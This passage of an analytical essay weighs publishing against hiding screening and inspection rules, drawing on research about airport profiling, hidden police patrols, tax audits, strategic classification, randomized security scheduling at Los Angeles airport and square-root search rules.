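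In the model, each terrorist has a deterrence threshold, T, which is the lowest chance of success he will accept. In one example, a lone terrorist has a T of 25% and a 60% chance of being classed as high risk. He succeeds 80% of the time under ordinary screening and 15% of the time under the closer search given to people classed as high risk. The example includes no random searches.

If the attacker doesn't make a trial trip, his overall chance of success is 0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 80% = 41%, so he attacks. If he does make one, there is a 60% chance that the airport flags him and he gives up. Otherwise he attacks with an 80% chance of success. The overall chance of a successful attack is then 0.4 × 80% = 32%, so the trial trip has made passengers safer.

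This result depends mainly on T. The next table shows the chance of a successful attack for different values of T, with the other numbers from the example unchanged.

| Lowest chance of success he accepts (T) | No trial trip | One trial trip |
|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 41% | 41% |
| Between 15% and 41% | 41% | 32% |
| Between 41% and 80% | 0%, he is deterred | 32% |
| Above 80% | 0%, he is deterred | 0%, he is deterred |

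Probing makes passengers safer only in the second row. In the third row it makes them less safe, because a cautious terrorist who would have stayed home learns that he is low risk and goes ahead. Martonosi and Barnett guess that T is equally likely to be anywhere from 25% to 75%. Averaged over that range, the chance of a successful attack in their example is 13% without probing and 32% with it. Because of deterrence, probing can help or hurt the defender depending on T, and their example happens to use a value for which it helps.

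The size of the group matters too. If two terrorists each have an independent 60% chance of being flagged, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be classed as low risk. Trial trips then raise the chance of a successful attack from 41% to 51%. Martonosi and Barnett say that similar examples exist for larger groups, with different numbers. They also doubt that the flags would be independent, since intelligence agencies may recognise connections between members and treat them all as high risk.

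The two papers disagree mostly because they make different assumptions about deterrence. Chakrabarti and Strauss implicitly assume that the group can always find somebody and will attack with whoever it finds. Martonosi and Barnett allow for the possibility that a discouraging trial ends the plot. Neither paper had data on how terrorists decide whether to continue. Martonosi and Barnett cite a Rand report as evidence that terrorist groups fear a humiliating failure, which suggests that T is not close to zero, but they call their own figures guesses. They also acknowledge that a terrorist who gives up on aeroplanes may attack something else.

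Supporters of CAPPS, the passenger-profiling program, also faced scepticism. One published estimate put the chance that profiling would select a terrorist at 90 to 96%, but CAPPS had flagged only six of the 19 hijackers on September 11. Staff picked out three more because of their travel documents. All nine still boarded, because the extra screening at the time did not look for box cutters.

On what to improve first, the two papers largely agree. If few passengers are searched at random, the chance of stopping an attempt in Martonosi and Barnett's model is approximately

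p₁ + C × (p₂ − p₁)

where p₁ is the detection rate of ordinary screening, p₂ is that of the closer search, and C is the chance that the profile flags the terrorist. They guess 20%, 50% and 50% for these, which gives 35%. Raising C by five percentage points adds only 1.5 points to the total. A five-point improvement to the screening that everyone goes through adds the full five, provided the closer search improves by the same amount. Ordinary screening also has no selection rule for anyone to discover.

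### What makes a hidden rule easy to learn

A year before *Carnival Booth*, the legal scholar Peter Swire described the general problem in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), using the example of a pit covered with leaves. The first intruder may well fall in, but his friends will walk around it. Hiding a defence therefore works less well when attackers can try again, learn from each attempt and share what they learn. A hidden camera is different because an intruder can walk past it many times without discovering it.

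Airport passengers know immediately when they are searched. If the profile were completely fixed, flags were visible and there were no random searches, a traveller could find out in one trip whether they fit it. French households could learn less about their benefits scores while the weights were secret, because 37% of the highest-scoring files went a year without a check. Suppose a household thought it had a 30% chance of such a score, and that households with lower scores were almost never inspected. A year without an inspection would reduce that estimate only to about 14%.

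An operator can make outcomes less visible. Chakrabarti and Strauss suggested sending flagged passengers' checked bags through a better scanner, out of sight, while other bags went through an ordinary one. But harmless people can't complain about a flag they don't know about.

Outsiders can learn an unpublished rule more easily when each trial involves little risk and they can repeat it soon. A traveller carrying nothing illegal risks only the fare and an unpleasant search, and can fly again next week. A taxpayer testing an audit rule normally files one return a year and may wait much longer to see whether anyone examines it. Trials are riskier when the operator can connect them, because several odd cases from the same group may themselves look suspicious.

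Even easy trials with visible outcomes are less useful if the rule changes before someone acts on the results. Suppose the operator revises its profile between a traveler's trips. With probability s his status stays the same, and otherwise the new profile flags him with probability 0.3. If he was not flagged on one trip, his chance of being flagged on the next is 0.3 × (1 − s). This is zero if all statuses carry over, 15% if half do, and 30% if none do.

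*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) analyzes this kind of learning mathematically. Strategic classification is the study of classifiers whose subjects change their features in response to the rule. In one of the paper's models, people can't see the current classifier, so they respond to a weighted average of earlier ones. The weighting can range from treating all earlier classifiers equally to considering only the most recent. If the operator never changes the rule, the average is the same as the current rule, so hiding it achieves nothing against people who have already learned it.

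An operator can't easily tell how much of a rule outsiders have learned. Swire agreed, in a comment that Shostack (2004) published on his computer-security blog, that the amount attackers learn from an attack is often difficult to estimate. He also considered the possibility that a hacker needs only enough information to get started, which is true of the group in *Carnival Booth*.

Swire recommends that defenders change their hidden defenses from time to time, preferably at random, whenever the benefit outweighs the burden. Profiles and Cnaf's weights are burdensome to change, but random selection changes who is searched on every trip.

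## When hiding a rule improves results and when publishing it does

Changing a hidden rule keeps people unsure of it, but this benefits an operator only if unsure people behave better than informed ones, which they don't always do. Some people who can't tell what an operator checks risk being caught anyway, and some honest people fail a test they could easily have passed had they known the rule.

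### Hidden and announced patrols

*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) compares hiding police speed patrols at random along a road with announcing where they are.

Suppose a driver gains 10 from speeding on a mile of road and pays a fine of 100 if a patrol is there. The road is 100 miles long and each patrol covers one mile. With 5 hidden patrols, the expected fine on any mile is 5, so everyone speeds everywhere. If the police announce the positions, drivers slow down on those 5 miles and speed on the other 95, which is a small improvement. With 15 hidden patrols, the expected fine is 15 and everyone obeys the limit. Announcing their positions would be a mistake, because drivers would speed on the other 85 miles.

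In general, if the fine is K, the gain per mile is V, and there are G patrols on Z miles, announcing is better when

K × G / Z < V < K

The first part means that hidden patrols are too few to deter anyone, and the second part means that a fine would deter people if it were certain. In the example, hiding the patrols becomes better once there are more than 10.

The police can also announce part of the truth. If they say that all 5 patrols are somewhere on a particular 49-mile stretch, the expected fine there is about 10.2 per mile, just enough to make drivers obey. The table shows the number of miles on which drivers obey the limit.

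| Patrols | Hidden anywhere | Exact miles announced | Hidden within an announced stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 49 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 | 89 |
| 15 | 100 | 15 | 100 |

An earlier version of the article, Lazear's *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (2004), gives a real example of this approach. For the Fourth of July weekend in 2004, the California Highway Patrol announced on television that it was looking for drunk drivers along 250 miles of Interstate 80. Police can also concentrate their efforts in time. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005), in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns*, find that police who want to minimise crime may do best to include random crackdowns, occasional periods of unusually heavy surveillance.

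Lazear applies the same model to tax, where the tax office may care about revenue as well as honesty. Suppose a return has 100 items, each with 10 of tax due, and the penalty for a false item is 100, including the unpaid tax. If the office checks 5 items and keeps them secret, the taxpayer cheats on everything and pays 500 in penalties. If it announces the 5 items, he reports those honestly, pays 50, and cheats on the other 95 without penalty. Secrecy brings in ten times as much money here but deters no cheating. If the office could check 15 items, secrecy would serve both aims, because the taxpayer would report all 100 items honestly and pay 1,000.

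The switch at 10 patrols is sudden because all the drivers are alike. If half of them gained only 3 from speeding, 5 hidden patrols would make that half obey on the whole road, whereas announcing the patrols would protect only 5 miles. An operator with few inspectors should therefore find out how tempted people are before publishing anything.

The model also measures success by adding up miles, which makes sense for speeding but not for smuggling, where one clear route is enough. If a smuggler has to cross a single mile and can choose which, 5 hidden patrols give the police a 5% chance of catching him, but if the patrols are announced he can avoid them all. Announcing where inspections happen can reduce the total number of small offences, but it is a bad way to stop someone who only needs to get through once.

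### Hiding the odds of an audit

Lazear's drivers know how many patrols there are but not where they are. A tax office can also hide the chance of an audit. The economists James Alm, Betty Jackson and Michael McKee studied this in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Institutional Uncertainty and Taxpayer Compliance* (1992). Participants received an income, decided how much of it to report, paid tax on that amount, and risked an audit and a fine. In some sessions they knew the tax rate, the fine and the chance of an audit, while in others the experimenters left them uncertain.

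In one experiment, uncertainty made people report more income when their taxes bought them nothing, but less when the taxes paid for something the whole group shared. Real taxes do pay for shared benefits, so the experiment is poor support for the idea that uncertainty makes taxpayers honest.

The experiment also provides little evidence about hiding a selection rule. Audits were random, so participants had no features they could adjust to avoid being audited. The experimenters hid something closer to the number of patrols in Lazear's model than to the criteria a tax office uses to pick returns.

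### Strategic classification and the price of opacity

Loan applicants can change what a lender sees, for example by paying down a credit card just before they apply. The standard model of strategic classification, which Moritz Hardt and colleagues published in 2016, covers such changes. In the model, the operator announces a rule, and each person then makes the change that gets them accepted with the least money or effort, or no change if acceptance isn't worth it. The operator knows how much money or effort each change takes, so it can predict how people will respond and choose the rule that will make the fewest mistakes once they have.

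Suppose applicants' true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10, those with 5 or more are qualified, and any applicant will raise their score by up to 1 point to get in. A published cut-off of 6 then sorts everyone correctly. Applicants between 5 and 6 raise their scores to 6 and get in, but someone at 4.9 would need 1.1 more points, which is over the limit. However, the tenth of applicants between 5 and 6 must make an extra effort to show that they are qualified.

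Now suppose the operator keeps the cut-off of 6 but hides it. A qualified applicant at 5.2 doesn't know she has to move, so she stays where she is and the operator rejects her. If everyone else between 5 and 6 does the same, the operator gets 10% of its decisions wrong.

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, study this kind of loss. They define the price of opacity as

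error when people respond to their guess at the rule − error when they respond to the rule itself

In the example it is 10 percentage points, so publishing the rule makes decisions more accurate.

A nearly correct guess may not help applicants much. Suppose they all believe the cut-off is 5.9 when it is really 6. Those between 4.9 and 5.9 raise their scores only to 5.9, and those between 5.9 and 6 think they have already passed. The operator still rejects everyone whose true score is between 5 and 6. The guess is wrong about only 1% of scores, but it leads to errors on 10% of applicants. If they guess 6.1 instead, only those between 5 and 5.1 lose out, because they think the cut-off is beyond their reach.

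Ghalme and colleagues call the people whose outcome changes the enlargement set. They prove that everyone in it would pass if the rule were public and fails because it is hidden. Some of these failures are improvements, since a public rule lets some unqualified people through. But there can't be more of these than the total number of mistakes the public rule makes. If a public rule gets 4% of cases wrong and hiding it changes the outcome for 10%, then at most 4% are corrections and at least 6% are new mistakes. The price of opacity is therefore at least 2 points. It must be positive whenever

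share of people in the enlargement set > 2 × (E + e)

where E is the error of the best possible public rule and e is the extra error of the one the operator actually has. The price can also be positive when this condition doesn't hold.

The first test used artificial data, with scores on a bell curve around the true standard. Each simulated applicant learned the rule from 4 to 4,096 examples of other people's scores and outcomes. The price of opacity was about 50 percentage points with the fewest examples and levelled off at about 30, even though applicants' guesses had become very accurate. The operator had set its cut-off well above the true standard to allow for gaming, and nearly half the population lay between the two, so a guess slightly below the cut-off left all of these people short of it.

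The second test used 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an American website where people lend to each other. Simulated applicants could change six features, such as their available credit and the amount they asked for. Hiding the rule raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants had few examples to learn from, and by about 4 points even when they had 4,096. With few examples, the secret rule rejected roughly half of the qualified applicants whom a public rule would have accepted.

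Ghalme and colleagues also used the site's social network to simulate what applicants would learn from friends and friends of friends. One applicant would have got her loan with her original features. But the lender had rejected nearly everyone she knew, so she misjudged the rule, changed her features and lost the loan. People with few contacts have less to learn from and are more likely to make such mistakes.

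These results show that secrecy can increase errors, but the size of the increase depends on the operator's questionable choice to design a rule for people who know it and then hide it from them. In the example, an operator that hid a cut-off of 5 would make no mistakes if nobody changed their score. The loan test also treats the website's own credit grade as the truth, so it doesn't show whether a public rule would have predicted repayment better. Ghalme and colleagues also found a set of artificial data for which secrecy still clearly reduced errors.

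The price was also negative in the Kenyan experiment, where payments varied with people's behaviour and there was no cut-off.

### When evaders can change more than honest people

The published cut-off of 6 worked because qualified and unqualified applicants could both raise their scores by 1. Suppose unqualified applicants can instead raise theirs by 3, perhaps because they are willing to lie.

No published cut-off now separates the two groups, because a qualified person with a true score of 5 can reach only 6, while an unqualified person at 4.9 can reach 7.9. With a cut-off of 6, the operator accepts unqualified people with true scores between 3 and 5, who are 20% of applicants. A cut-off of 8 keeps out everyone unqualified but also rejects qualified people between 5 and 7, who are another 20%. A cut-off between 6 and 8 produces both kinds of mistake, which together always affect 20% of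 applicants.

The table shows the share of decisions that are wrong.

| | Best published cut-off | Hidden cut-off of 5, nobody changes | Hidden cut-off of 5, all the unqualified learn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone can raise a score by 1 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| The unqualified can raise theirs by 3 | 20% | 0% | 30% |

Secrecy is much more valuable in the second row, but a leak is also more damaging, because the operator has set its hidden cut-off for people who don't adapt. If more than two-thirds of the unqualified people who could benefit from knowing the cut-off learn it, the hidden cut-off does worse than the best published one.

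The second row fits a drug smuggler who can change his ticket-buying habits more easily than an ordinary traveller can. The first row is closer to an exam or a loan application, where people who meet the standard can usually also meet a somewhat higher one. Before deciding whether to publish a rule, an operator should therefore find out which group can more easily change the features the rule uses, and how large the difference is.

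### Publishing a rule to change what people do

In the examples so far, raising a score doesn't make anyone better qualified. *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) considers an employer that can benefit from applicants' efforts to raise their scores. The employer can't observe talent, so it uses two features. The first is education, which is hard to acquire, though easier for talented people, and makes people more productive. The second, such as wearing glasses, is more common among talented people but doesn't affect their work, and anyone can acquire it very easily.

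An employer might judge applicants by their education and by a second feature, such as wearing glasses, that is more common among talented people. Applicants know that education counts, but they don't know about the glasses unless the employer publishes the rule. Once it does, everyone puts on glasses and the feature becomes useless. Wang and colleagues find that the employer may still gain by publishing, because talented people can no longer rely on their glasses and so have more reason to get an education.

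For example, suppose 100 people apply and half are talented. A talented worker is worth 1.5 times the wage to the employer, an untalented one is worth nothing, and education raises the value of either by 0.4 times the wage. Of the talented applicants, 80% wear glasses, compared with 20% of the untalented. Education costs a talented applicant half the wage and an untalented one more than the whole wage.

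With a secret rule, the employer can hire the 50 applicants with glasses, of whom 40 are talented. Its profit is 40 × 0.5 − 10 × 1, or 10 wages. A talented applicant already has an 80% chance of a job, so paying for an education isn't worthwhile. With a public rule, glasses reveal nothing, and the average uneducated applicant is worth only 0.75 of a wage. The employer hires only educated people, all the talented get an education, and the profit is 50 × 0.9, or 45 wages. (The secret rule has a second stable outcome in which the talented get an education anyway. The employer would then gain nothing by publishing.)

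The talented are worse off under the public rule, because each earns a wage but spends half of it on education, whereas before the rule was public each had an 80% chance of a full wage at no cost. Wang and colleagues find that applicants and the employer usually have opposite preferences about publishing the rule, although in some cases both prefer publication. They also find that an employer may have more reason to publish when the superficial feature predicts talent well, because talented people then have the least reason to make an effort.

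The assumptions fit hiring, education and perhaps credit, but they fit customs inspections poorly. Honest travellers who work harder to look honest don't help the customs office. The only improvement that would help is a smuggler giving up smuggling. If publishing a rule persuaded him to stop, it would be because he now expected to be caught, which is closer to Lazear's argument than to this one.

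### Revealing part of a rule

*Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) models an operator that can reveal some of what it knows. Everyone starts with the same beliefs about which rules the operator may be using and how likely each is. The operator can rule out some of these rules but can't lie, so it can't rule out the one it uses. People then revise their beliefs and make whatever change gives them the best expected result.

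This can help in the earlier example, where applicants need an initial score of 5 to be qualified and can all raise their scores by up to 1. Suppose the operator's cut-off is fixed at 5.6. If it publishes the cut-off, unqualified people between 4.6 and 5 get in, and 4% of decisions are wrong. If it says nothing, and applicants think there is a 50% chance that the cut-off is 5.6 and that it could otherwise be 8 or 9, they will raise their scores by at most 0.5, because a 50% chance of success justifies only half as much effort. The operator then wrongly rejects the 1% of people between 5 and 5.1. If it truthfully rules out 9, and this makes applicants 60% sure of 5.6, they will raise their scores by up to 0.6, which is enough for all the qualified people and none of the others to get in.

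An operator free to choose its cut-off could have published 6 and done equally well. Cohen and colleagues also give an example where no published cut-off works. Scores run evenly from 0 to 2, only people at 1.9 or above are qualified, and anyone would raise their score by up to 1 to get in. The best public cut-off is 2, the highest possible score, but people between 1 and 1.9 can still reach it, so 45% of decisions are wrong. Suppose the cut-off is 2, but people think there is a 90% chance that it is 1.8 and only a 10% chance that it is 2. Most of those who raise their scores then stop at 1.8. Only people above 1.9 think going on to 2 is worth the effort, so every decision is correct.

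This accuracy depends on a false belief. People between 0.9 and 1.8, who are 45% of the population, go to the trouble of changing but gain nothing. They would probably stop believing in a cut-off of 1.8 after seeing a few people with that score get rejected. The operator also has to know what people believe. Cohen and colleagues prove that even with this knowledge, finding the best information to release can be computationally intractable, although it is tractable when people think all possible rules are equally likely.

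Two other proven results don't depend on exactly what people believe, for cut-offs at or above the true standard. Publishing the cut-off minimises the number of qualified people the operator rejects. Revealing nothing never lets in more unqualified people than publishing the cut-off does. In a screening system, a rejected qualified person corresponds to a harmless person the system flags, so secrecy tends to produce more false positives and publication tends to let more evaders through. The second result should apply to determined criminals as well as ordinary applicants, because not knowing a cut-off doesn't help anyone reach it.

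*Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) instead assumes that people respond to uncertainty by expecting the worst. The operator announces a set of possible rules without saying how likely each one is, and privately uses one of them. A regulator limits how large or varied the set can be. People make a change only if it would get them accepted under every rule in the set. For example, if an employer announces that its interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms, a candidate who is good at only one must prepare for both or give up.

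Hiding only the cut-off achieves little in this model. Suppose the operator announces that the cut-off is between 5.5 and 6 and secretly uses 5.5. Cautious applicants aim for 6, so the result is the same as if the operator had published 6. Hikri and Rosenfeld prove that announcing a range of cut-offs has the same effect as making changes harder for applicants. This can reduce gaming, but it can't raise the maximum achievable accuracy.

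Uncertainty about a rule's features and weights can make screening more accurate. Each possible rule excludes some ways of getting accepted, and several simple rules together can sort people in a way that no single one could. Hikri and Rosenfeld tested this on artificial data designed to show the effect. A rule that did not account for gaming was right 62.9% of the time, compared with 88.4% for a published rule that did. Accuracy rose to 94.5% when the operator announced two possible rules and to 99.2% when it announced three.

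Another test used census data from Alabama to predict who had a job, with simulated changes in behaviour. Accuracy improved as the regulator allowed wider ranges for the weights, but then levelled off, and the operator stopped using the extra freedom. When an operator built its rule for full publication and added the uncertainty afterwards, its accuracy quickly fell to 50%, no better than chance in a sample where half the people had jobs. As in the loan test, this operator had designed its rule for people who would respond differently from those it faced.

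Many job candidates may assume the worst because they don't want to waste months of preparation. Criminals are probably less likely to do so. A terrorist willing to attack with a 25% chance of success, as Martonosi and Barnett think possible, won't give up just because one of three announced rules would catch him. Someone who can probe the system may also be able to work out which of the three is real.

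### Counting mistakes when evaders are rare

The price of opacity has another limitation when an operator is looking for something rare, because it counts every mistake equally. In the earlier example of 100 offenders among 1,000,000 people, the secret rule makes 10,019 mistakes, nearly all of them false positives. If half of the people it flags change their behaviour once it is public, the total falls to about 5,060, but the rule misses 60 offenders instead of 20.

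The price of opacity is positive, at about half a percentage point, so by this measure the operator should publish. But publishing also means missing 40 more offenders while sparing about 5,000 harmless people a search, or about 125 searches avoided for each additional offender missed. A shop looking for people who misuse its returns policy might accept that exchange, but an airport looking for bombs would not.

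The airport's reason for secrecy also depends on offenders not learning the rule. If the same 40 offenders would have learned it anyway, by probing or from a leak, publishing it lets no additional offenders through. The only effect of secrecy is then about 5,000 more searches of harmless people.

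## Random selection as a substitute for a secret rule

An operator that expects evaders to learn its rule can choose some or all of its inspections at random. It can then publish the whole policy, including the odds of inspection for each kind of case, and keep only the outcome of each draw secret until the inspection starts, much as someone using a published cipher keeps only the key secret.

### Two gates and one team

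Suppose one security team has to protect two gates. An attacker gains 2 by getting through the first gate and 1 by getting through the second, but nothing if he meets the team. If the team always guards the first gate, he goes to the second and gains 1.

Now suppose the team guards the first gate with probability p and the second gate otherwise. The attacker can expect 2 × (1 − p) at the first gate and 1 × p at the second. Both equal 2/3 when p is 2/3. The team can announce this policy, because knowing it doesn't help the attacker find a better gate.

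The odds of guarding each gate have to reflect what that gate is worth. If the team tosses a fair coin, the attacker goes to the first gate and expects to gain 1, as much as he would against a team that never moved. The table shows his expected gain under each policy, with and without knowing where the team is before he chooses.

| Policy | He knows only the odds | He also knows today's draw |
|---|---|---|
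| Always guard the first gate | 1 | 1 |
| Toss a fair coin | 1 | 1.5 |
| Guard the first gate two-thirds of the time | 0.67 | 1.33 |

The best policy is worse than no randomness at all if the draw leaks.

This attacker always attacks, because he loses nothing if he fails. If the penalty for being caught is more than about 1.4, the team can set its odds of guarding each gate so that he has an expected loss at both, and he does better not to attack. If the team always guards the first gate, no penalty can deter him, because he knows the second is unguarded.

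### Security games at Los Angeles airport

Researchers call problems like this security games. The defender commits to a set of probabilities, and the attacker observes them and picks the best target. Economists call any game with this order of moves a Stackelberg game. The usual solution is the set of probabilities that serves the defender best against an attacker who knows them and responds optimally. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) calls this solution a strong Stackelberg equilibrium.

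Committing openly can make the defender better off. Pita, Jain and colleagues (2009), in *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security*, give an example in which the defender chooses between two actions, one of which always has a payoff 1 higher than the other. An attacker who expects the higher-payoff action responds in a way that leaves the defender with a payoff of 2. If the defender commits to choosing by coin toss, the attacker's best response changes and the defender gets an average payoff of 3.5.

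Pita and colleagues built ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring over Routes), a program that schedules police work at Los Angeles International Airport (LAX). The police started using it in August 2007 to place vehicle checkpoints on the roads into the airport, and in November to assign dog patrols to the eight terminals. *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) reports that the police had previously run one checkpoint a day, left it in place all day and followed a fixed, repeating sequence. Anyone who recorded the sequence could predict which roads would have no checkpoint.

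The program needs estimates of how much damage an attack on each target would do, how likely the police are to stop it, and what kinds of attacker they may face. It calculates the best probabilities and uses them to draw a random schedule. For example, if there are two checkpoints for three roads, and roads A and B matter much more than C, the program might cover A and B together 70% of the time, A and C 15%, and B and C 15%. Road C then has a checkpoint 30% of the time, so an attacker can't count on finding it open. Officers can override the schedule, though doing so often would change the probabilities the program calculated. Taylor and colleagues report that in practice officers didn't override it.

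Most of the evidence that the odds are well chosen comes from the model itself. On one Friday's data, three dog teams that ARMOR assigned scored 1.37 on the model's scale of expected results for the police, while six teams equally likely to go to any terminal scored −1.47. The model assumes that attackers want what the police think they want and choose the best target. In laboratory experiments, paid volunteers played the attacker in a game about pirates guarding treasure, and ARMOR's schedules again did better than equal odds, even when the volunteers couldn't observe the defence.

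The airport's own record is harder to interpret. In January 2009, seven stops at the checkpoints turned up firearms, including one car with 22 guns. Police reported more arrests for drugs and concealed firearms after ARMOR arrived, according to Pita, Bellamane and colleagues (2009), and they kept the program for ten years, according to *AI for Social Impact* (2020). But Taylor and colleagues mention that a larger security budget had also let the police run several checkpoints at once instead of one. More checkpoints would probably find more guns under any schedule. There is also no sign that these drivers had studied the odds, so the seizures are weak evidence of how ARMOR would perform against someone who had.

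Nobody could measure deterrence, because that would require counting attacks people decided not to make. Taylor and colleagues also thought it impractical, and possibly unethical, to switch the program on and off to compare results.

The police were open about using ARMOR, and local television, newspapers and *Newsweek* all covered it, but they withheld how many types of attacker the model included. ARMOR would work without this secrecy, since the model assumes that attackers already know the odds, but the number might have revealed what the police were worried about.

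### Repeated attempts and single attacks

If an operator inspects each case with probability r, and inspections never miss anything, its chance of catching someone who tries n times is

1 − (1 − r)^n

| Inspection rate | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

Randomly selecting 5% of trips for inspection gives about a 64% chance of catching someone who tries 20 times. If an inspection finds contraband only three-quarters of the time, the chance falls to 53%. Under random selection, 19 successful trips don't make the twentieth any safer, unlike trial trips past the fixed profile in *Carnival Booth*.

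At a 5% inspection rate, a smuggler gets through 19 times on average before his first inspection, and those trips may be worth making even if he is then caught. If each one earns him $5,000, smuggling stops being profitable only when the penalty costs him more than $95,000. As with Lazear's hidden patrols, a low rate deters people only if the penalty is many times larger than the gain from a single offense.

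Random selection at a low rate is a poor defence when a single successful attack would be catastrophic. If an airport searches 5% of passengers at random, someone planning one attack has a 95% chance of avoiding a search. If he is willing to go ahead with only a 25% chance of success, as Martonosi and Barnett thought possible, the airport would have to search more than 75% of passengers to deter him, even if its searches never failed.

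People also seem to see any chance of avoiding a check as an opportunity. Bearth, Hofer and colleagues (2021), in *Increasing the deterrence of airport security checks by managing expectations through communication*, asked 510 people to imagine smuggling a parcel onto a plane. Some saw an airport website that described ordinary checks on every passenger, and others saw a version that also announced random checks at busy times. On a scale from 1 to 11, people who had read about random checks rated their chance of success at about 6.0, compared with 4.8 for the rest. They were also more likely to choose a weekend flight, when the airport would be busy. A notice that additional checks could happen anywhere and at any time made no significant difference to participants' ratings.

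The participants were ordinary people with nothing at stake, and both groups said they felt about equally deterred. They also reasonably thought that checks on some passengers are easier to beat than checks on all. But Bearth and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people rated random checks as easier to beat whether the airport screened 30% of passengers or 90%. An airport that replaced universal screening with random checks might therefore lose more deterrence than the odds of being checked would justify. At LAX, the random checkpoints were added to the screening that every passenger went through.

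### How far to favour the likeliest suspects

An operator that has some idea who is dangerous can inspect those people more often and still leave the choice to chance. In *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (2009), William Press shows that in one common situation, making someone who is ten times as suspicious ten times as likely to be searched is no better than ignoring the suspicions altogether.

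In his model, exactly one person in a population is guilty, and p is the known probability that it is a particular person. Each search picks that person with probability q. Searches never fail, but checkpoints keep no record of whom they have cleared, so they may search the same innocent person repeatedly. If the guilty person has probability q of being picked each time, it takes 1/q searches on average to find him. Averaged over everyone who might be guilty, the expected number of searches is

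sum of p / q over all the people

Suppose one of two suspects is guilty, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If each search is equally likely to pick either suspect, finding the guilty one takes an average of 0.8/0.5 + 0.2/0.5, or 2, searches. If the chance of being picked is proportional to suspicion, the average is 0.8/0.8 + 0.2/0.2, which is also 2. Searching in proportion to suspicion finds the likelier suspect quickly if he is guilty, but if the other suspect is guilty, it takes five searches on average, including four of the innocent man.

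The best selection probabilities are proportional to the square root of p. Raising q slightly for one person shortens the expected search by p / q² for each unit of probability added, so the expected search is shortest when p / q² is the same for everyone. For the two suspects, the best probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3, and the average falls to 0.8/(2/3) + 0.2/(1/3), or 1.8. Scientific American's *Math against Profiling* states that someone nine times as suspicious as another person should be searched three times as often.

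The next table gives the average number of searches needed to find the guilty person. It adds a larger example, in which there is a 50% chance that he is one of 10 suspects and a 50% chance that he is one of 990 other people.

| Method | Two suspects | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Equal odds | 2 | 1,000 |
| Odds proportional to suspicion | 2 | 1,000 |
| Odds proportional to the square root of suspicion | 1.8 | About 600 |
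| Everyone once, in random order | 1.5 | About 500 |
| Everyone once, most suspicious first | 1.2 | About 256 |

Profiling fails here because it searches the same people again. Scientific American attributes the failure to how vastly innocent people outnumber terrorists, but the example with two suspects shows that the result doesn't depend on this. The last two rows, whose formulas appear in *Information Weighted Sampling for Detecting Rare Items in Finite Populations* (Hoogstrate and Klaassen, 2013), show how much an operator gains by recording whom it has cleared. In these examples, a checkpoint that keeps such a record but treats everyone as equally suspicious does better than one that uses the square-root rule.

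Hoogstrate and Klaassen also note that the rule requires the operator to know the probabilities exactly and to exempt no one who might be guilty, because the search would never end if the exempt person were the culprit. If searches sometimes fail, the best odds of searching a person are proportional to the square root of p / s, where s is the chance that a search of that person succeeds. The operator should therefore search people more often if they are better at hiding things.

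A record of past searches is of little use at an airport, because someone who was harmless last month may be carrying a bomb today, and there is little time for repeated searches. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng makes this objection in *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports* (Meng, 2012). A terrorist with a bomb passes the checkpoint once, so the airport should minimise his chance of escaping that one time by searching as many of the most suspicious people as it can and nobody else.

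Meng's example has 880 passengers, one of whom is a terrorist, and enough staff for 220 searches. The terrorist has a 40% chance of being among the 40 high-risk passengers, a 50% chance of being among the 200 medium-risk passengers, and a 10% chance of being among the 640 low-risk passengers. The middle column below gives Meng's results. The last column shows what happens if the terrorists have learned how the airport assesses risk and send somebody from the low-risk group.

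| Whom the airport searches | Chance of escape | Chance of escape if they send a low-risk person |
|---|---|---|
| The 220 most suspicious | 15% | 100% |
| People picked by the square-root rule | 34% | 88% |
| People picked with equal odds | 75% | 75% |

Meng acknowledges that terrorists may game any unequal scheme but leaves this out of the calculation, even though it largely determines which method is best. Searching the 220 most suspicious passengers works very well as long as terrorists can't find someone outside that group, so it depends on secrecy, unlike giving everyone equal odds of being searched. With these numbers, it remains the best of the three methods unless more than 60% of terrorists can send a low-risk person. An airport unsure how much terrorists know could use most of its searches on passengers who fit the profile and spread the rest over everyone else, so that every passenger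 has some chance of being searched.

### Random checks as a measurement

Random inspections also let an operator estimate how many errors its rule misses. Suppose a benefits office has a million files. Its rule flags 100,000, and the office finds errors in half of them. It doesn't know how many of the other 900,000 files contain errors. If it checks 2,000 of those at random and finds errors in 200, it can estimate that about 90,000 of the 900,000 contain errors. The rule has therefore caught only about 36% of all the files with errors.

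Counting the results of ordinary inspections gives a distorted picture because the rule has already concentrated on likely cases. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they test mostly people with symptoms. In the model in *Confidence in the dynamic spread of epidemics under biased sampling conditions*, a share r of the population is infected, and infected people are B times as likely as others to be tested. The share of tests that come back positive is then

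r × B / (r × B + 1 − r)

If 18% of benefit files contain a large overpayment, and the office is three times as likely to inspect those files as the others, about 40% of the files it inspects will contain one. An office that took 40% as the true rate would overestimate it by more than a factor of two. Any new rule built on those inspections would also be distorted. Cnaf avoided this by using randomly drawn files.

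A steady random sample can also reveal evasion. If a rule starts finding fewer offenders but random checks of all cases find as many as before, evasion is a likelier explanation than a drop in offending, and the cases found by the random checks show what the evaders have changed.

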